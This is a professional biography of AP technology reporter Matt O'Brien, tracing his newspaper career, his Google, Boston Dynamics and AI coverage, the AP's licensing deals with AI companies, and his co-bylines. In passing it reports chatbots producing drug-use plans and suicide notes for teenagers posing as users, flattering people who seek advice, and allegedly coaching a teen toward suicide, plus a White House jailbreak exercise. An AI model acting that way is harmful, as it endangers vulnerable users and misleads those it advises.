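# Matt O'Brien, Associated Press technology reporter: a professional biography

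## From local newspapers to the AP's Rhode Island statehouse job

Matt O'Brien covers technology and artificial intelligence for the Associated Press (AP) from Providence, Rhode Island. He joined the AP in December 2015 to report on Rhode Island's state government and later moved to technology. Before joining the AP, he worked for newspapers in Massachusetts and in the San Francisco Bay Area, where his subjects included immigration, elder care and Google. Prowly's *Matt O'Brien*, an entry in a commercial database of press contacts, lists him as a business and technology reporter in the AP's Providence bureau.

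The fullest account of his earlier career is the Associated Press' hiring notice, *Matt O'Brien joining AP as state government reporter in RI*. Its six short paragraphs give no dates except the day he would start. Because an employer wrote it to introduce a new colleague, its praise calls for some caution. Some of the missing dates come from dated stories, and the rest are inferred.

The AP is a news agency, or wire service, that says it dates from 1846 in Report for America's *Joseph Cappelletti*, a profile of one of its Michigan reporters. It is a cooperative that distributes its reports to member newspapers and broadcasters, according to *Associated Press Closing Rhode Island Office*, from the Providence news site GoLocalProv. An AP reporter's work therefore appears in many outlets. The notice of O'Brien's hiring for a job in Providence, for example, is on the website of KSL, a broadcaster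 in Salt Lake City. Outlets usually keep the reporter's byline. When Fortune ran an AP story in April 2025 about Microsoft workers who said the company had fired them after a protest, it credited "Matt O'Brien and The Associated Press".

That double credit quickly distinguishes him from other journalists with the same name. Another Matt O'Brien wrote about economics for The Washington Post. Chris O'Brien is even easier to confuse with him because both men covered much the same subject for the San Jose Mercury News, so a technology story there credited only to "O'Brien" could be by either man. MediaShift's *Chris O'Brien* describes him as a business reporter at the paper who had covered Silicon Valley since 1999.

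### Massachusetts, Oakland and the immigration stories

O'Brien has a degree in international studies from Johns Hopkins University. Early in his career he worked in Massachusetts for The Sun of Lowell and the Sentinel & Enterprise of Fitchburg. The AP did not give the years or order of these jobs, or say what he covered.

His next known employers were the Oakland Tribune and the Contra Costa Times, on the eastern side of San Francisco Bay, where he covered the immigration beat. The Associated Press credited him with awards for stories about child migrants from Central America and refugees from Bhutan, but did not name the awards or the stories.

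The Bhutanese stories are easier to trace. The refugees were people of Nepali descent who fled ethnic tension and persecution in Bhutan in the early 1990s. They lived in camps in eastern Nepal for nearly two decades, and Bhutan refused to take them back. They then resettled in cities across North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and several hundred reached Oakland and neighbouring Alameda. The Contra Costa Times covered them in at least two stories, which survive as extracts, without bylines, on religious news sites. The newspaper and the subject match the AP's description, so O'Brien may well have written one or both, but this is unconfirmed.

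One of them, reprinted in The Aquila Report under the title *As refugees adapt to American life competing faiths tug for their attention*, profiles a family seven months after it landed in California. The mother, 64 and a lifelong Hindu, had found a Baptist church in Alameda and was trying to persuade her reluctant relatives to convert. Part of her reasoning was that Christians were the majority in the United States and the family ought to move towards them. Her daughter-in-law, who a year earlier had kept house in a bamboo and thatch hut without electricity, had a job making pizzas. Her son had worked his way up to a full-time job at a grocery.

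The other story was about the community as a whole. Hinduism Today (2012) carried an extract dated October 13 of that year, when the refugees held their first public celebration of Dasain, a 15-day Hindu festival. A year-old community organisation used the occasion to release a survey of 91 Bhutanese residents of the two cities. About 68 percent were living in poverty by the federal measure, 42 percent had no job, and more than half reported ailments related to stress. The sample was small and the organisation had reason to draw attention to its members' needs, but this was the first survey of their well-being. It also puts the family portrait in context, since 47 percent of those surveyed were Hindu, 34 percent Buddhist and 15 percent Protestant.

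### Valley Springs Manor

According to the hiring notice, O'Brien helped expose lax state oversight in the licensing of a "disgraced senior care facility" while at the Oakland Tribune. The AP did not name the facility, but it was almost certainly Valley Springs Manor, an assisted-living home in Castro Valley, south-east of Oakland. California's Department of Social Services closed the home in October 2013 while residents were still inside. The Washington Times (2013) reported on October 28 that 14 patients, many of them bedridden or in wheelchairs, had spent two days with only a cook, a janitor and a caretaker to look after them. Later reports put the number of residents at 19.

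The link to O'Brien is a joint byline in California Healthline's *Analysts Took No Corrective Action at Closed Long-Term Care Facility*, part of a daily digest of health policy news. It credits one passage to "Nelson/O'Brien" of the Oakland Tribune and Contra Costa Times, with the date November 3. The identification is slightly uncertain because only surnames appear, but the newspapers, the subject and the name all match the AP's account.

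By then the scandal centred on the regulator rather than the owners. The San Francisco Chronicle had found in state documents that licensing analysts visited Valley Springs Manor on four consecutive days, from October 22 to 25, for a total of nearly 21 hours. They recorded a shortage of food, a lack of diapers, missed medications and a missing resident, but took no corrective action. After the last visit, an analyst told the cook that the home would face a $3,800 fine for operating without a licence. The department's spokesman, Michael Weston, told Nelson and O'Brien that staff had clearly not followed procedures, which he called "unacceptable", but he would not say whether the analysts would face discipline.

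The Contra Costa Times also tested whether a family choosing a home could have discovered this beforehand. A 1998 California law required every assisted-living home to show its licensing reports to consumers on request, and the department was supposed to make each home's public file available immediately. The newspaper asked for the files. According to the Associated Press' *Public Access to California Assisted Care Facility Records Difficult to Find*, the evaluations were behind a security checkpoint at a state office in Oakland, and officials refused access to case files, citing confidentiality. One resident, who had moved in with her husband less than a month before the closure, told the paper she had known nothing about the owners' history of fines, health violations and lawsuits. The division responsible for these records monitored about 7,500 homes, so the problem extended far beyond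 Castro Valley.

The AP's summary named the newspaper but no reporter. It described a story published on a Sunday after the closure and before November 10. November 3, 2013 was a Sunday, so this was probably the Nelson and O'Brien article or a companion to it. Weston told the newspaper that the department had begun in May to shut two homes belonging to the same family, but that the ordinary process allowed owners a long time to appeal. Concern about Valley Springs Manor later led the state to order an emergency closure, he said. The owner's lawyer disputed the account of abandonment, arguing that the remaining workers had been there to help and would be paid.

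The finding closest to the AP's phrase about licensing came at the end of November, when California Healthline's *Calif. Failed To Conduct Background Check on Owner of Castro Valley Assisted-Living* reported that the state had failed to check the owner's background. A federal health watchdog had imposed $800,000 in penalties on her over alleged negligent care at other facilities. Those facilities came under the Department of Public Health, and the Department of Social Services had not compared its records with that department's. The digest took this from an AP item and named no reporter, so it is unclear who uncovered it. Several newsrooms were working on Valley Springs Manor at once, and "helping" fairly describes O'Brien's part in the exposure.

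### The Google beat

O'Brien was working for the East Bay papers in November 2013, according to the Valley Springs credit. By April 2015 he was covering Google as a business and technology reporter for the San Jose Mercury News. The Mercury News, the Tribune and the Contra Costa Times all belonged to the Bay Area News Group, so he may have changed newspapers without changing employers.

Companies are hard to cover as a beat because the people who know most about them often have reasons to keep quiet. O'Brien (2015) had this difficulty in *Google Takes Over Aging Moffett Field and Its Airship Hangars*. Google declined to discuss its plans before it took control of Moffett Federal Airfield, a 1,000-acre site three miles from its headquarters, under a 60-year lease from NASA worth $1.16 billion. It planned to turn three enormous airship hangars into laboratories for robots, space rovers and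 high-altitude balloons that carry internet connections.

O'Brien examined Google's winning bid for the lease, which committed the company to putting new siding on Hangar One, the oldest and largest of the three hangars, within two years of receiving permits. He found in public documents that the runways were used by satellite companies' cargo flights, military transport planes, a secretive flying-car startup and Google executives' jets. He also reported that two environmental agencies had cleared the way for the takeover in March by sending letters assuring Google's subsidiary, Planetary Ventures, that it would not be liable for the site's continuing toxic clean-up.

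O'Brien used interviews to add details that the documents lacked. A NASA official admitted that the agency had not maintained the hangars "for a couple decades", and a wooden beam had fallen in Hangar Three in February while NASA was still completing the transfer. Lenny Siegel, a Mountain View city councilman who had organised a campaign to save Hangar One, explained why the building mattered to the area. Some enthusiasts regretted that the hangars would not become public monuments, while others thought that research suited the buildings' original purpose. The piece also includes a good deal of naval history, including the 1935 loss off Big Sur of the USS Macon, an airship the Navy had kept in Hangar One.

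Siegel evidently found the article useful. On the morning it appeared, April 1, 2015, he sent the opening of O'Brien's story to a mailing list about the environmental condition of military sites. He added that Google still had to obtain permits for Hangar One, and that its two years would begin only after it had them.

### Hired for the Rhode Island statehouse

AP editors Karen Testa, who ran the agency's east region, and William J. Kole, its news editor for New England, announced O'Brien's appointment as state government reporter in Rhode Island. Kole called him a "relentless and thorough reporter with a knack for cultivating sources". O'Brien was to begin in Providence on December 7.

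O'Brien started at the AP on Monday, December 7, 2015. The AP gave the date without the year, but 2015 is the only one that fits. He was still writing for the Mercury News in April 2015, and the AP ran his story about the Rhode Island presidential primary of April 2016.

The AP also praised O'Brien for using records to hold big business and public institutions to account. Testa and Kole used much the same terms to announce another New England appointment in the Associated Press' *Marina Villeneuve named AP government reporter for Maine*, crediting Villeneuve with using data and public records to hold officials and institutions accountable. The wording is therefore much better evidence of what these editors looked for in a government reporter than of what set O'Brien apart. Still, the Moffett Field story supports the AP's description of him.

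A statehouse reporter covers a US state's legislature, governor and agencies. David Klepper held the AP's statehouse post in Providence for three years until 2014. According to the Associated Press (2014), he wrote for a national audience about Rhode Island's fiscal crisis, including budget cuts, a municipal bankruptcy and an attempt to rein in billions of dollars in pension liabilities. He found that a state lawmaker's military record was fraudulent. He also noticed a line in the budget that ended funding for treating compulsive gamblers, less than a month after the state had expanded casino-style gambling. Much of this work came from reading official documents closely, which O'Brien had already been doing in California.

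One of O'Brien's stories from the post, listed on PBS News' page of his work, *Matt O'Brien, Associated Press*, is much lighter. It covers Bernie Sanders's win in the Democratic presidential primary on Block Island, a small resort community off Rhode Island's southern coast. Election officials there had needed emergency ballots, and a ferry brought them. O'Brien gave a patient ferry captain some of the credit for Sanders's victory.

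PBS dated the story April 27 without a year. The story is from 2016, the day after Rhode Island's primary, because Sanders's other presidential run was in 2020, when the state did not vote until June. Statehouse reporters ordinarily cover matters like the supply of ballots to one island, since state and local governments run elections. The contested presidential nomination gave this story a much wider readership, and the AP's distribution allowed a national broadcaster to pick it up.

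## Covering technology and AI for the AP

O'Brien left the Rhode Island statehouse beat for technology between late April 2016 and June 2018, probably by early 2018. After the Block Island story, the next story on his PBS News author page is dated August 21. In it he reported that Microsoft had discovered fake websites imitating two conservative American organisations, the Hudson Institute and the International Republican Institute, and had linked the sites to the Russian government. The year was almost certainly 2018, because Microsoft made its announcement on a Tuesday, August 21 fell on a Tuesday that year, and midterm elections were approaching. A story about a Facebook security breach affecting 50 million accounts followed on September 28.

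PBS publishes only a selection of AP stories, so this gap does not show when he made the move. O'Brien's story about the robotics company Boston Dynamics, first published on June 5, 2018, helps narrow the date. One newspaper's version, *Maker of fearsome animal robots is edging into the light*, credits him as "AP Technology Writer", the earliest known use of that title for him. He wrote that the company had been refusing requests for information for months, so he had probably started on the beat by the beginning of that year.

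The AP's technology reporters belong to its business staff. David Hamilton, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, took charge of them as technology editor, according to Fox Business' *Associated Press names Hamilton to lead coverage of technology*. The announcement gives his start date as October 5 without a year, but it was probably 2015, when October 5 was a Monday. If Hamilton was still in the job two years later, he was O'Brien's first editor on the beat.

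O'Brien stayed in Providence, far from the companies he had covered in California. Roush (2019) reported in *AP hires Lerman to cover tech, Ortutay moving to San Francisco* that the AP had hired Rachel Lerman in January 2019 for its San Francisco technology team, and that her subjects would include Google. O'Brien's best-known early technology story was about a company much closer to Providence.

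### Boston Dynamics

The Associated Press commended O'Brien for his reporting on a "secretive, military-funded" robot maker near Boston. The undated commendation does not name the company, but it mentions frightening YouTube videos of animal-like robots. That description fits Boston Dynamics, of Waltham, Massachusetts, and closely matches the June 2018 story.

In *Maker of fearsome animal robots slowly emerges from stealth*, O'Brien (2018) tried to find out what Boston Dynamics intended to do with its robots. People had watched some of the company's videos almost 30 million times, but neither it nor its Japanese owner, SoftBank, would discuss its work. Staff turned O'Brien away when he visited the headquarters. He interviewed 10 people who had worked with the company or its founder, Marc Raibert, including eight former employees. Raibert then agreed to a brief interview at a robotics conference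 in late May.

The former employees described Boston Dynamics as more like a well-funded research laboratory than a business. O'Brien found records in a federal contracting database of more than $150 million in defence funding for the company since 1994. That funding began to decline after Google bought the company in 2013 and ruled out military work. Several people familiar with that period said Google's managers became frustrated that the company was not concentrating on a product it could sell. By 2016, Google was looking for a buyer.

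SoftBank would not explain its plans either, so O'Brien read the company's job advertisements. One sought a "robot evangelist" to find uses for the machines in logistics, construction and commercial security. Raibert told him that the first commercial product in the company's 26 years would be SpotMini, a robot about as heavy as a Labrador retriever. Boston Dynamics planned to make 1,000 a year and sell them to businesses as camera-equipped security guards.

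O'Brien also asked whether the company had ever considered proposals to arm its robots, but it did not answer. Raibert did not rule out future military uses but played down the fear that the robots might kill people. "I don't think the robots by themselves are scary," he said. Several former employees recalled that the idea of arming them had occasionally prompted jokes or discomfort at work, though few colleagues took it seriously.

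Former employees could describe the company's past better than its plans under a new owner, and O'Brien wrote that its larger purpose remained murky. The contract records and job advertisements gave him evidence that did not depend on memory. He let one former employee speak anonymously, explaining that the person feared losing opportunities in a small, close-knit industry. As with Google's plans for Moffett Field, he combined documents with interviews to report on a company that would say little.

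In a companion article, *Scary robot videos not what they seem*, O'Brien (2018) drew on interviews with former employees and on Raibert's public comments to explain what the videos left out. He wrote that the robots were real but that the videos could sometimes mislead.

### Facial recognition and hiring software

O'Brien's main Boston Dynamics story did not use the term "artificial intelligence", but within a year AI had become a subject of its own in his work. On April 8, 2019, Insurance Journal, a trade publication, ran a story under his sole byline about an MIT researcher who had angered Amazon by exposing bias in facial recognition software. O'Brien opened with the technology's spread into everyday life, which made her dispute with Amazon relevant to the wider public.

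On November 24, 2021, the same publication carried his story about New York City's attempt to become the first to rein in AI hiring tools. He began with job candidates, who rarely know when hidden software is rejecting their résumés or analysing their video interviews. His coverage had moved from a researcher who found a fault in an AI product, the subject of a 2019 story, to a government that wanted rules for such products.

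PBS News ran several of his AI stories between those two. Its author pages leave out co-authors, so some may be joint work. Two from early 2020 were again about facial recognition. In February, YouTube and Venmo demanded that Clearview AI, a New York company that works with police, stop taking facial data from their sites. In March, Microsoft withdrew its investment from an Israeli startup whose software scanned faces at military checkpoints.

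The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for using AI in war that February. They required people to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI systems, including those that search aerial images for targets. According to the story, the principles were weaker than the restrictions others had favoured.

A few days earlier, as the coronavirus spread, O'Brien had examined whether AI could detect disease outbreaks faster than people. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, had issued the first public alert outside China on December 30, but PBS answered the question in its headline with "Not quite". In May he wrote about smartphone apps for tracing infections, first covering the privacy people would give up by using them and, two weeks later, the practical problems that had emerged.

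AI was still only part of his beat. Fortune published stories under his byline alone about warehouse workers adapting to robots in December 2019, Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial in October 2020, and TikTok's request for a court to intervene against an order from President Trump in November 2020.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022 greatly increased the demand for AI news. By early May 2023, O'Brien's author page at Fortune listed a story about "grim warnings" from prominent figures in AI about its future. On May 10, Fortune ran his solo story about the White House's work with hackers to find faults in ChatGPT by trying to "jailbreak" it, or get around the safeguards that limit its answers.

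In 2024 he reported on how the government should treat open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and modify. Fortune dated his solo story about the White House's position July 30. He also wrote a year-end review of AI, which the Rhode Island outlet Ocean State Media also carried. He described 2023 as a year of wonder about the technology and 2024 as the year of trying to make it useful. The AP had hired another reporter, Sarah Parvini, to cover AI in June 2024, according to *AP hires Parvini to cover artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2024).

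Much of his work in 2025 covered the money and legal disputes behind AI. On June 13, Fortune published his solo report that Meta was paying $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the AI company Scale. Meta was also hiring Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for a team working on "superintelligence", a term for AI far more capable than people. On June 24, O'Brien covered a copyright ruling on Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The ruling was a victory for the AI industry, but Anthropic still faced claims that it had pirated books. On September 5, PBS News carried his story that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle those claims.

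In August 2025 he covered a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers and sending it harmful prompts. In some of the interactions, the chatbot produced detailed plans for drug use or eating disorders, and even suicide notes. The AP reviewed the interactions itself, which allowed it to check the group's account of the answers. The review could not show how often teenagers receive such advice, because the group had chosen the prompts.

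Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 required much faster reporting. On February 24, PBS published an AP report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic's chief executive until Friday to allow unrestricted military use of the company's technology or risk losing its government contract. The AP's source was an unnamed person familiar with the two men's meeting.

By February 26, Anthropic had said publicly that new contract language from the Defense Department made "virtually no progress" on preventing the use of Claude for mass surveillance. The company was still willing to negotiate. That Friday, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, which could stop military suppliers from working with it. Within three days, events had confirmed the anonymous account of the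 deadline.

O'Brien also returned to robots in December 2025, when he reported from a humanoid robot summit in Silicon Valley. Fortune ran his solo story with a headline calling China "the clear winner". Much nearer home, he covered Regent Craft, a Rhode Island startup that had built an electric winged vessel. The vessel skims above the water at up to 180 miles an hour, and the US military had shown interest in it.

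Fortune's list includes other solo stories of his from the first half of 2026, on a wide range of subjects. In March he covered a lawsuit over the death of a 36-year-old man who had come to regard Google's Gemini chatbot as his wife. Later that month he wrote about how chatbots tend to flatter people who ask them for advice. In May he reported Google's discovery that hackers had used AI to break into computers. On June 2 Fortune published two of his stories, one about a new AI order from Trump and the other about Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public.

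On July 18, 2026, Fortune ran his solo story about a Chinese AI model that competed with Claude and ChatGPT. The headline described the model as "just as good and half the price". That wording is weak evidence of O'Brien's own judgement, because outlets often write their own headlines for AP stories. The Boston Dynamics story, for example, had one headline about the company emerging "from stealth" and another about it edging "into the light".

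### The AP's agreement with OpenAI

O'Brien covers OpenAI, which does business with the AP. On July 13, 2023, they announced that OpenAI would license part of the AP's text archive and the AP would use OpenAI's technology and product expertise. They did not disclose the financial terms, according to PBS News' *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories* (2023). Companies such as OpenAI need large quantities of writing, such as a news agency's archive, to develop language models, the systems behind chatbots.

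The AP has disclosed the arrangement in its stories. In May 2024 it reported that OpenAI had made a similar deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal. That story, *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*, ends with a separate statement that the AP and OpenAI "have a licensing and technology agreement" covering part of the AP's text archives. O'Brien contributed to the story.

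The disclosure was less complete in a story he wrote with a colleague two years later, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). It reported on July 9 that The New York Times, the Daily News and other outlets had accused OpenAI of hiding evidence in their copyright case. The last paragraph mentioned that the AP was the first to announce a licensing deal with OpenAI, in 2023. Readers could not tell from this whether the deal was still running, and the story did not mention that the AP had agreed six weeks earlier to sell OpenAI its election results.

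That agreement, announced on May 27, 2026, covers vote counts in national, state and local races through the 2028 general election, according to the Associated Press' *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026). OpenAI planned to show live counts in the United States and Brazil starting in the autumn, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). MediaPost, which covers the media and advertising industries, gave the end date as 2029, but the AP's announcement is the better authority on its contract.

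The AP therefore still has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, but it is less certain that the original archive licence remains in force. MediaPost described the election agreement as an expansion of an existing deal, which suggests the licence is still active, but the AP's description of the new contract covers only election results.

OpenAI is no longer the only AI developer with an AP contract. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, wrote that licensing brings in most of the AP's revenue and that Google had announced an agreement in January 2025 for a live AP news feed in Gemini. He also cited an Adweek report that Anthropic had signed a licensing deal with the AP just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Adweek's sources were two unnamed people, and the AP did not comment on the record, but on election night Claude credited the AP when users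 asked for the latest polling data. On November 30, the AP announced a commercial agreement with Apple to supply news to its Siri AI assistant (Associated Press, *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, 2026).

These contracts give the AP a financial interest in several companies that O'Brien covers. They also give it an interest in the principle that AI companies should pay for news, which is close to what the newspapers suing OpenAI want a court to uphold. The first interest could bias coverage in favor of the AI companies, and the second in favor of the newspapers. Neither is evidence that the contracts have influenced O'Brien's reporting, and the July 2026 story set out the newspapers' accusations against OpenAI in detail.

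### Current title and latest bylines

O'Brien's job is still best described as "technology reporter", the title the AP used in its commendation. The AP called him a "Business Writer" in its May 2024 story about News Corp, but its technology reporters are part of the business staff, so the different title doesn't necessarily mean he had a different job. The July 9, 2026 story gave him no title and placed him in Providence.

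His latest known solo byline is the July 18 story about the Chinese model. On July 27 he shared a byline on a related story about Americans in the technology industry who do not mind if a "good enough" AI model comes from China. That story was still the newest entry on his Fortune author page in mid-August 2026.

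## Reporters who regularly share his bylines

About 40 percent of the stories on O'Brien's Fortune author page have shared bylines. Barbara Ortutay's name appears beside his 18 times, while Chan Ho-Him, who worked with him on a July 27 story about Chinese AI models, appears only once. His co-writers include technology colleagues and reporters who cover the White House, Congress and the military.

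### Counting the co-bylines

Fortune's list of O'Brien's stories begins on July 2, 2019 and contains 182 stories. He shares the byline on 73 of them with at least one other reporter. He had 38 co-writers, 24 of whom appear only once. The count leaves out a 2021 story he shares with "Bloomberg", because that is a news agency.

The table shows everyone with at least three joint stories. Nine of the 73 stories have two partners, so one story can count towards two rows.

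| Reporter | Joint stories | Years | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara Ortutay | 18 | 2021–2026 | Elon Musk's Twitter; Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI; lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT |
| Tom Krisher | 6 | 2022–2024 | Musk's purchase of Twitter, his Tesla robot and his role in government |
| Haleluya Hadero | 5 | 2022–2024 | AI-generated sexual images; Twitter; companies adopting AI |
| Sarah Parvini | 5 | 2024–2025 | AI policy, the 2024 election and AI-generated art |
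| Kelvin Chan | 4 | 2021–2025 | Digital art, Microsoft's purchase of Activision, Musk's lawsuit and an app that Apple and Google removed |
| Josh Boak | 3 | 2023–2026 | The White House and AI |
| Mary Clare Jalonick | 3 | 2023 | Congress and technology |

Seven more reporters appear twice: Michael Liedtke, Konstantin Toropin, Linley Sanders, Bernard Condon, Ali Swenson, Thalia Beaty and Mae Anderson. Swenson's two stories are both about Trump's "AI Action Plan" and dated July 23, 2025, so they may be versions of a single AP report. Two of Jalonick's stories, both from September 13, 2023, cover the same Senate meeting. Counting each pair as one story would lower the share of stories with joint bylines only from 40 to 39 percent, but it would leave Jalonick with two stories and Swenson with one.

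The share of his stories with joint bylines was highest in 2022, at 16 of 29. Nearly all of the joint stories that year were about Musk and Twitter. In 2024 the share was 8 of 24.

Fortune's list includes only some of O'Brien's AP stories. It omits one on his PBS News page about Google's promise not to build AI tools for oil and gas drillers, and one on Colorado Politics in which the attorneys general of California and Delaware warned OpenAI about ChatGPT's safety. He shared the byline on some of the missing stories. Jocelyn Noveck appears only once on the list, for an August 2023 story about artists suing AI companies, but she and O'Brien also wrote the July 2026 story about OpenAI and the newspapers.

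The selection could also affect the ranking. A business magazine has good reason to pick up stories about Musk, and he or his companies are the subject of 24 of the 73 joint stories. The list may therefore overstate how often O'Brien works with Ortutay and Krisher. Only five of the 182 stories date from 2019 and 2020, so the list is little help in identifying his co-writers from his early years on the technology beat.

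A ranking based on O'Brien's author page at Quartz, another business news site, would be very different. The page names Liedtke, with the title "AP Technology Writer", beside O'Brien on many stories. Three of these appeared within nine days in spring 2024: one about the meaning of "artificial general intelligence", one about a data breach at AT&T, and one about Vice President Kamala Harris and federal agencies' use of AI. Fortune credits all three to O'Brien alone.

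Fortune's bylines are more believable than Quartz's. In March 2024, Fortune also gave O'Brien sole credit for *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, about an engineer who said the company's AI image generator made such pictures too easily. The Columbian newspaper printed the same AP report as *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, also under O'Brien's name alone. Quartz's site probably attached Liedtke's name to some stories he did not write. He may have worked on some of the others, but its author page doesn't show which.

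Even an accurate byline does not show how reporters divided the work. O'Brien's name comes first in 36 of the 73 joint stories and another reporter's in the other 37. If the first name belongs to the lead writer, he led about half of them, but not all newsrooms follow that rule.

### Barbara Ortutay and the Musk stories

Ortutay was an AP technology reporter when she began sharing bylines with O'Brien. The agency had moved her to San Francisco in 2019, according to Roush's report on its technology hiring. Their first joint story on Fortune's list, from November 2021, covered Facebook's decision to shut down its face recognition system and delete the faceprints of more than a billion users.

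Half of their 18 stories date from the last three months of 2022. On October 28, Ortutay, Krisher and O'Brien (2022) reported in *‘The bird has been freed’* that Musk had taken control of Twitter and fired three top executives. Twitter was based in San Francisco, so Ortutay was probably in the same city as the company, while O'Brien was in Providence.

Over the next 16 days, Fortune ran six more stories by Ortutay and O'Brien about the takeover, some with a third reporter. Musk dismissed Twitter's board and named himself sole director. He then defended mass layoffs, and the company withdrew a new grey check mark for accounts less than a day after introducing it. He tried to reassure advertisers but didn't convince them. By November 13, he had also fired outsourced workers who looked for hateful and harmful posts.

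The two reporters were still covering the story in December, when Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council moments before the group was due to meet the company. According to Fortune, David Klepper shared the byline with them on the next day's article, about how Musk was changing what users saw in their feeds. He is almost certainly the David Klepper who held the AP's statehouse post in Providence before O'Brien.

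Krisher's six stories with O'Brien are all about Musk, but they cover more than Twitter. An October 1, 2022, story covered Tesla's first showing of a humanoid robot, which failed to impress AI experts. Their last joint story, from November 2024, was about how Musk's businesses might figure in his campaign to cut government regulations.

No 2023 story on the list has both Ortutay's and O'Brien's names. By 2025 they were covering Musk again, this time in court. Musk had sued OpenAI in early 2024, accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, of "perverting" its mission. Fortune's list shows that O'Brien wrote about the suit with Chan and Beaty when it was new.

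Ortutay shared the byline on stories about three later stages of the case. In February 2025, the judge called Musk's claim of irreparable harm a "stretch". A month later the judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business but offered to hold a trial, according to Fortune. The trial was under way by May 12, 2026, when Ortutay and O'Brien reported on Altman's testimony about his past dealings with Musk. Altman defended himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson". That is their most recent joint story on the list.

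They have also covered lawsuits from families who blame ChatGPT for deaths. In August 2025, according to Fortune, they reported that the parents of a 16-year-old were suing OpenAI and Altman, alleging that the chatbot had coached their son into taking his own life. In December, they and Dave Collins wrote about a wrongful death suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It concerned a former technology worker whose "paranoid delusions" had led to a murder-suicide.

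### Hadero, Parvini and Liedtke

Hadero and O'Brien first wrote together about Twitter, and later about the harm that image generators can do. The best example of the later work is their December 20, 2023 story about research by the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found that developers were training leading AI image generators on data containing thousands of pictures of child sexual abuse. Image generators learn to make new pictures from those in their training data, so the finding concerned how companies build these systems as well as how people misuse them.

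Two months earlier, Hadero and O'Brien had covered a watchdog's warning that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could flood the internet without new controls, according to Fortune's headline. Their last joint story on the list, from August 2024, was about boys who used AI to make fake nude photographs of female classmates, and a lawsuit that might stop the practice. Hadero's five stories with him do not establish her formal beat, and it is unclear whether she is still at the AP.

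Parvini covered AI. By July 12, 2024, soon after the AP hired her, she and O'Brien had shared a byline on a story about lawmakers' concern that competition for AI talent was concentrating the industry in fewer companies. On July 30, they reported that Trump's presidential campaign planned to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which the campaign called "dangerous" and said hindered innovation, according to Fortune.

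Their story about Harris, published on September 15, 2024, focused less on her AI policy than on why venture capitalists in the technology industry supported her. One described backing her as an attempt to "buy the right type of risk". After Trump won, Parvini and O'Brien followed up their July report. They wrote on January 24, 2025, that he had signed an order to remove Biden's AI policies and to develop AI "free from ideological bias".

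The last of O'Brien and Parvini's five joint stories, in March 2025, was about the trend of using ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. Fortune's headline included the studio founder's earlier remark that AI animation left him "utterly disgusted". Parvini was therefore still at the AP nine months after she was hired, but her later employment is unclear.

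Liedtke shares bylines with O'Brien less often than one would guess from Quartz's page. Fortune's list has two of their joint stories, nearly two years apart. The first was about Google's release of its Gemini AI in December 2023. Liedtke held the same title as O'Brien, AP Technology Writer.

The second, on September 9, 2025, followed up O'Brien's report of Anthropic's settlement with authors. Liedtke and O'Brien reported that the judge was far from ready to accept the deal. "We'll see if I can hold my nose and approve it," the judge said, according to Fortune, and he took two weeks to consider it. Liedtke was therefore still at the AP in September 2025.

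### Reporters from other beats

A technology reporter in Providence could easily miss AI's local effects elsewhere. In September 2023, O'Brien and Hannah Fingerhut reported on Microsoft's data centres in Iowa, which a city worried would strain home water supplies. Microsoft's water consumption had risen 34 percent, and Fortune's headline attributed the increase to AI tools.

The month before, O'Brien had shared a byline with Travis Loller and Bruce Schreiner on a story about a technology company that promoted its connection to MIT. The company had left schoolchildren in Kentucky stranded for a week, and had done the same in Ohio the previous autumn. Sean Murphy worked with him in August 2024 on a story about police officers who use AI to write their reports.

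Some of his co-writers brought knowledge of security. In March 2021, he and Frank Bajak reported on a hack of security cameras that exposed the dangers of mass surveillance. Fortune's list shows that eight days later O'Brien had the sole byline on a report that US authorities had charged a "hacktivist" with breaking into Verkada, a video-camera startup. That June, he and Eric Tucker covered a Microsoft executive's statement that the targeting of Americans' data was "routine".

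Many of O'Brien's other shared bylines are on Washington stories. He and Jalonick covered the closed-door meeting in September 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, asked Musk, Bill Gates and other technology leaders whether the government should regulate AI. "Every single person raised their hands," Schumer said. Boak and O'Brien covered AI policy at the White House, including Biden's AI order that October. They were still sharing bylines in April 2026, when they reported that the White House chief of staff would meet Anthropic's chief executive about the company's new Mythos model, according to Fortune.

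Collin Binkley shared a byline with O'Brien on a May 21, 2026, story reporting that Trump was calling off a widely anticipated order to rein in AI. O'Brien wrote the June 2 story about the order Trump signed instead on his own.

Toropin's two joint stories with O'Brien cover Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In the first, which Fortune published on February 27, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demands over the military use of AI. The second, on March 6, reported that the Pentagon had officially designated the company a supply chain risk. In December 2022, O'Brien and Tara Copp had reported that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract.

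A January 2026 story by Sanders and O'Brien featured a 70-year-old Home Depot employee who consulted AI on his phone about once an hour and thought his job would suffer without it. In April they interviewed people who were resisting the technology.

O'Brien also shares bylines on news outside his usual subjects. In April 2023, he and Janie Har wrote about the friends of Bob Lee, a technology executive fatally stabbed in San Francisco. On January 3, 2026, he shared a byline with Josh Funk and Audrey McAvoy on a story about airlines cancelling hundreds of flights across the eastern Caribbean after a US raid on Venezuela, according to Fortune.
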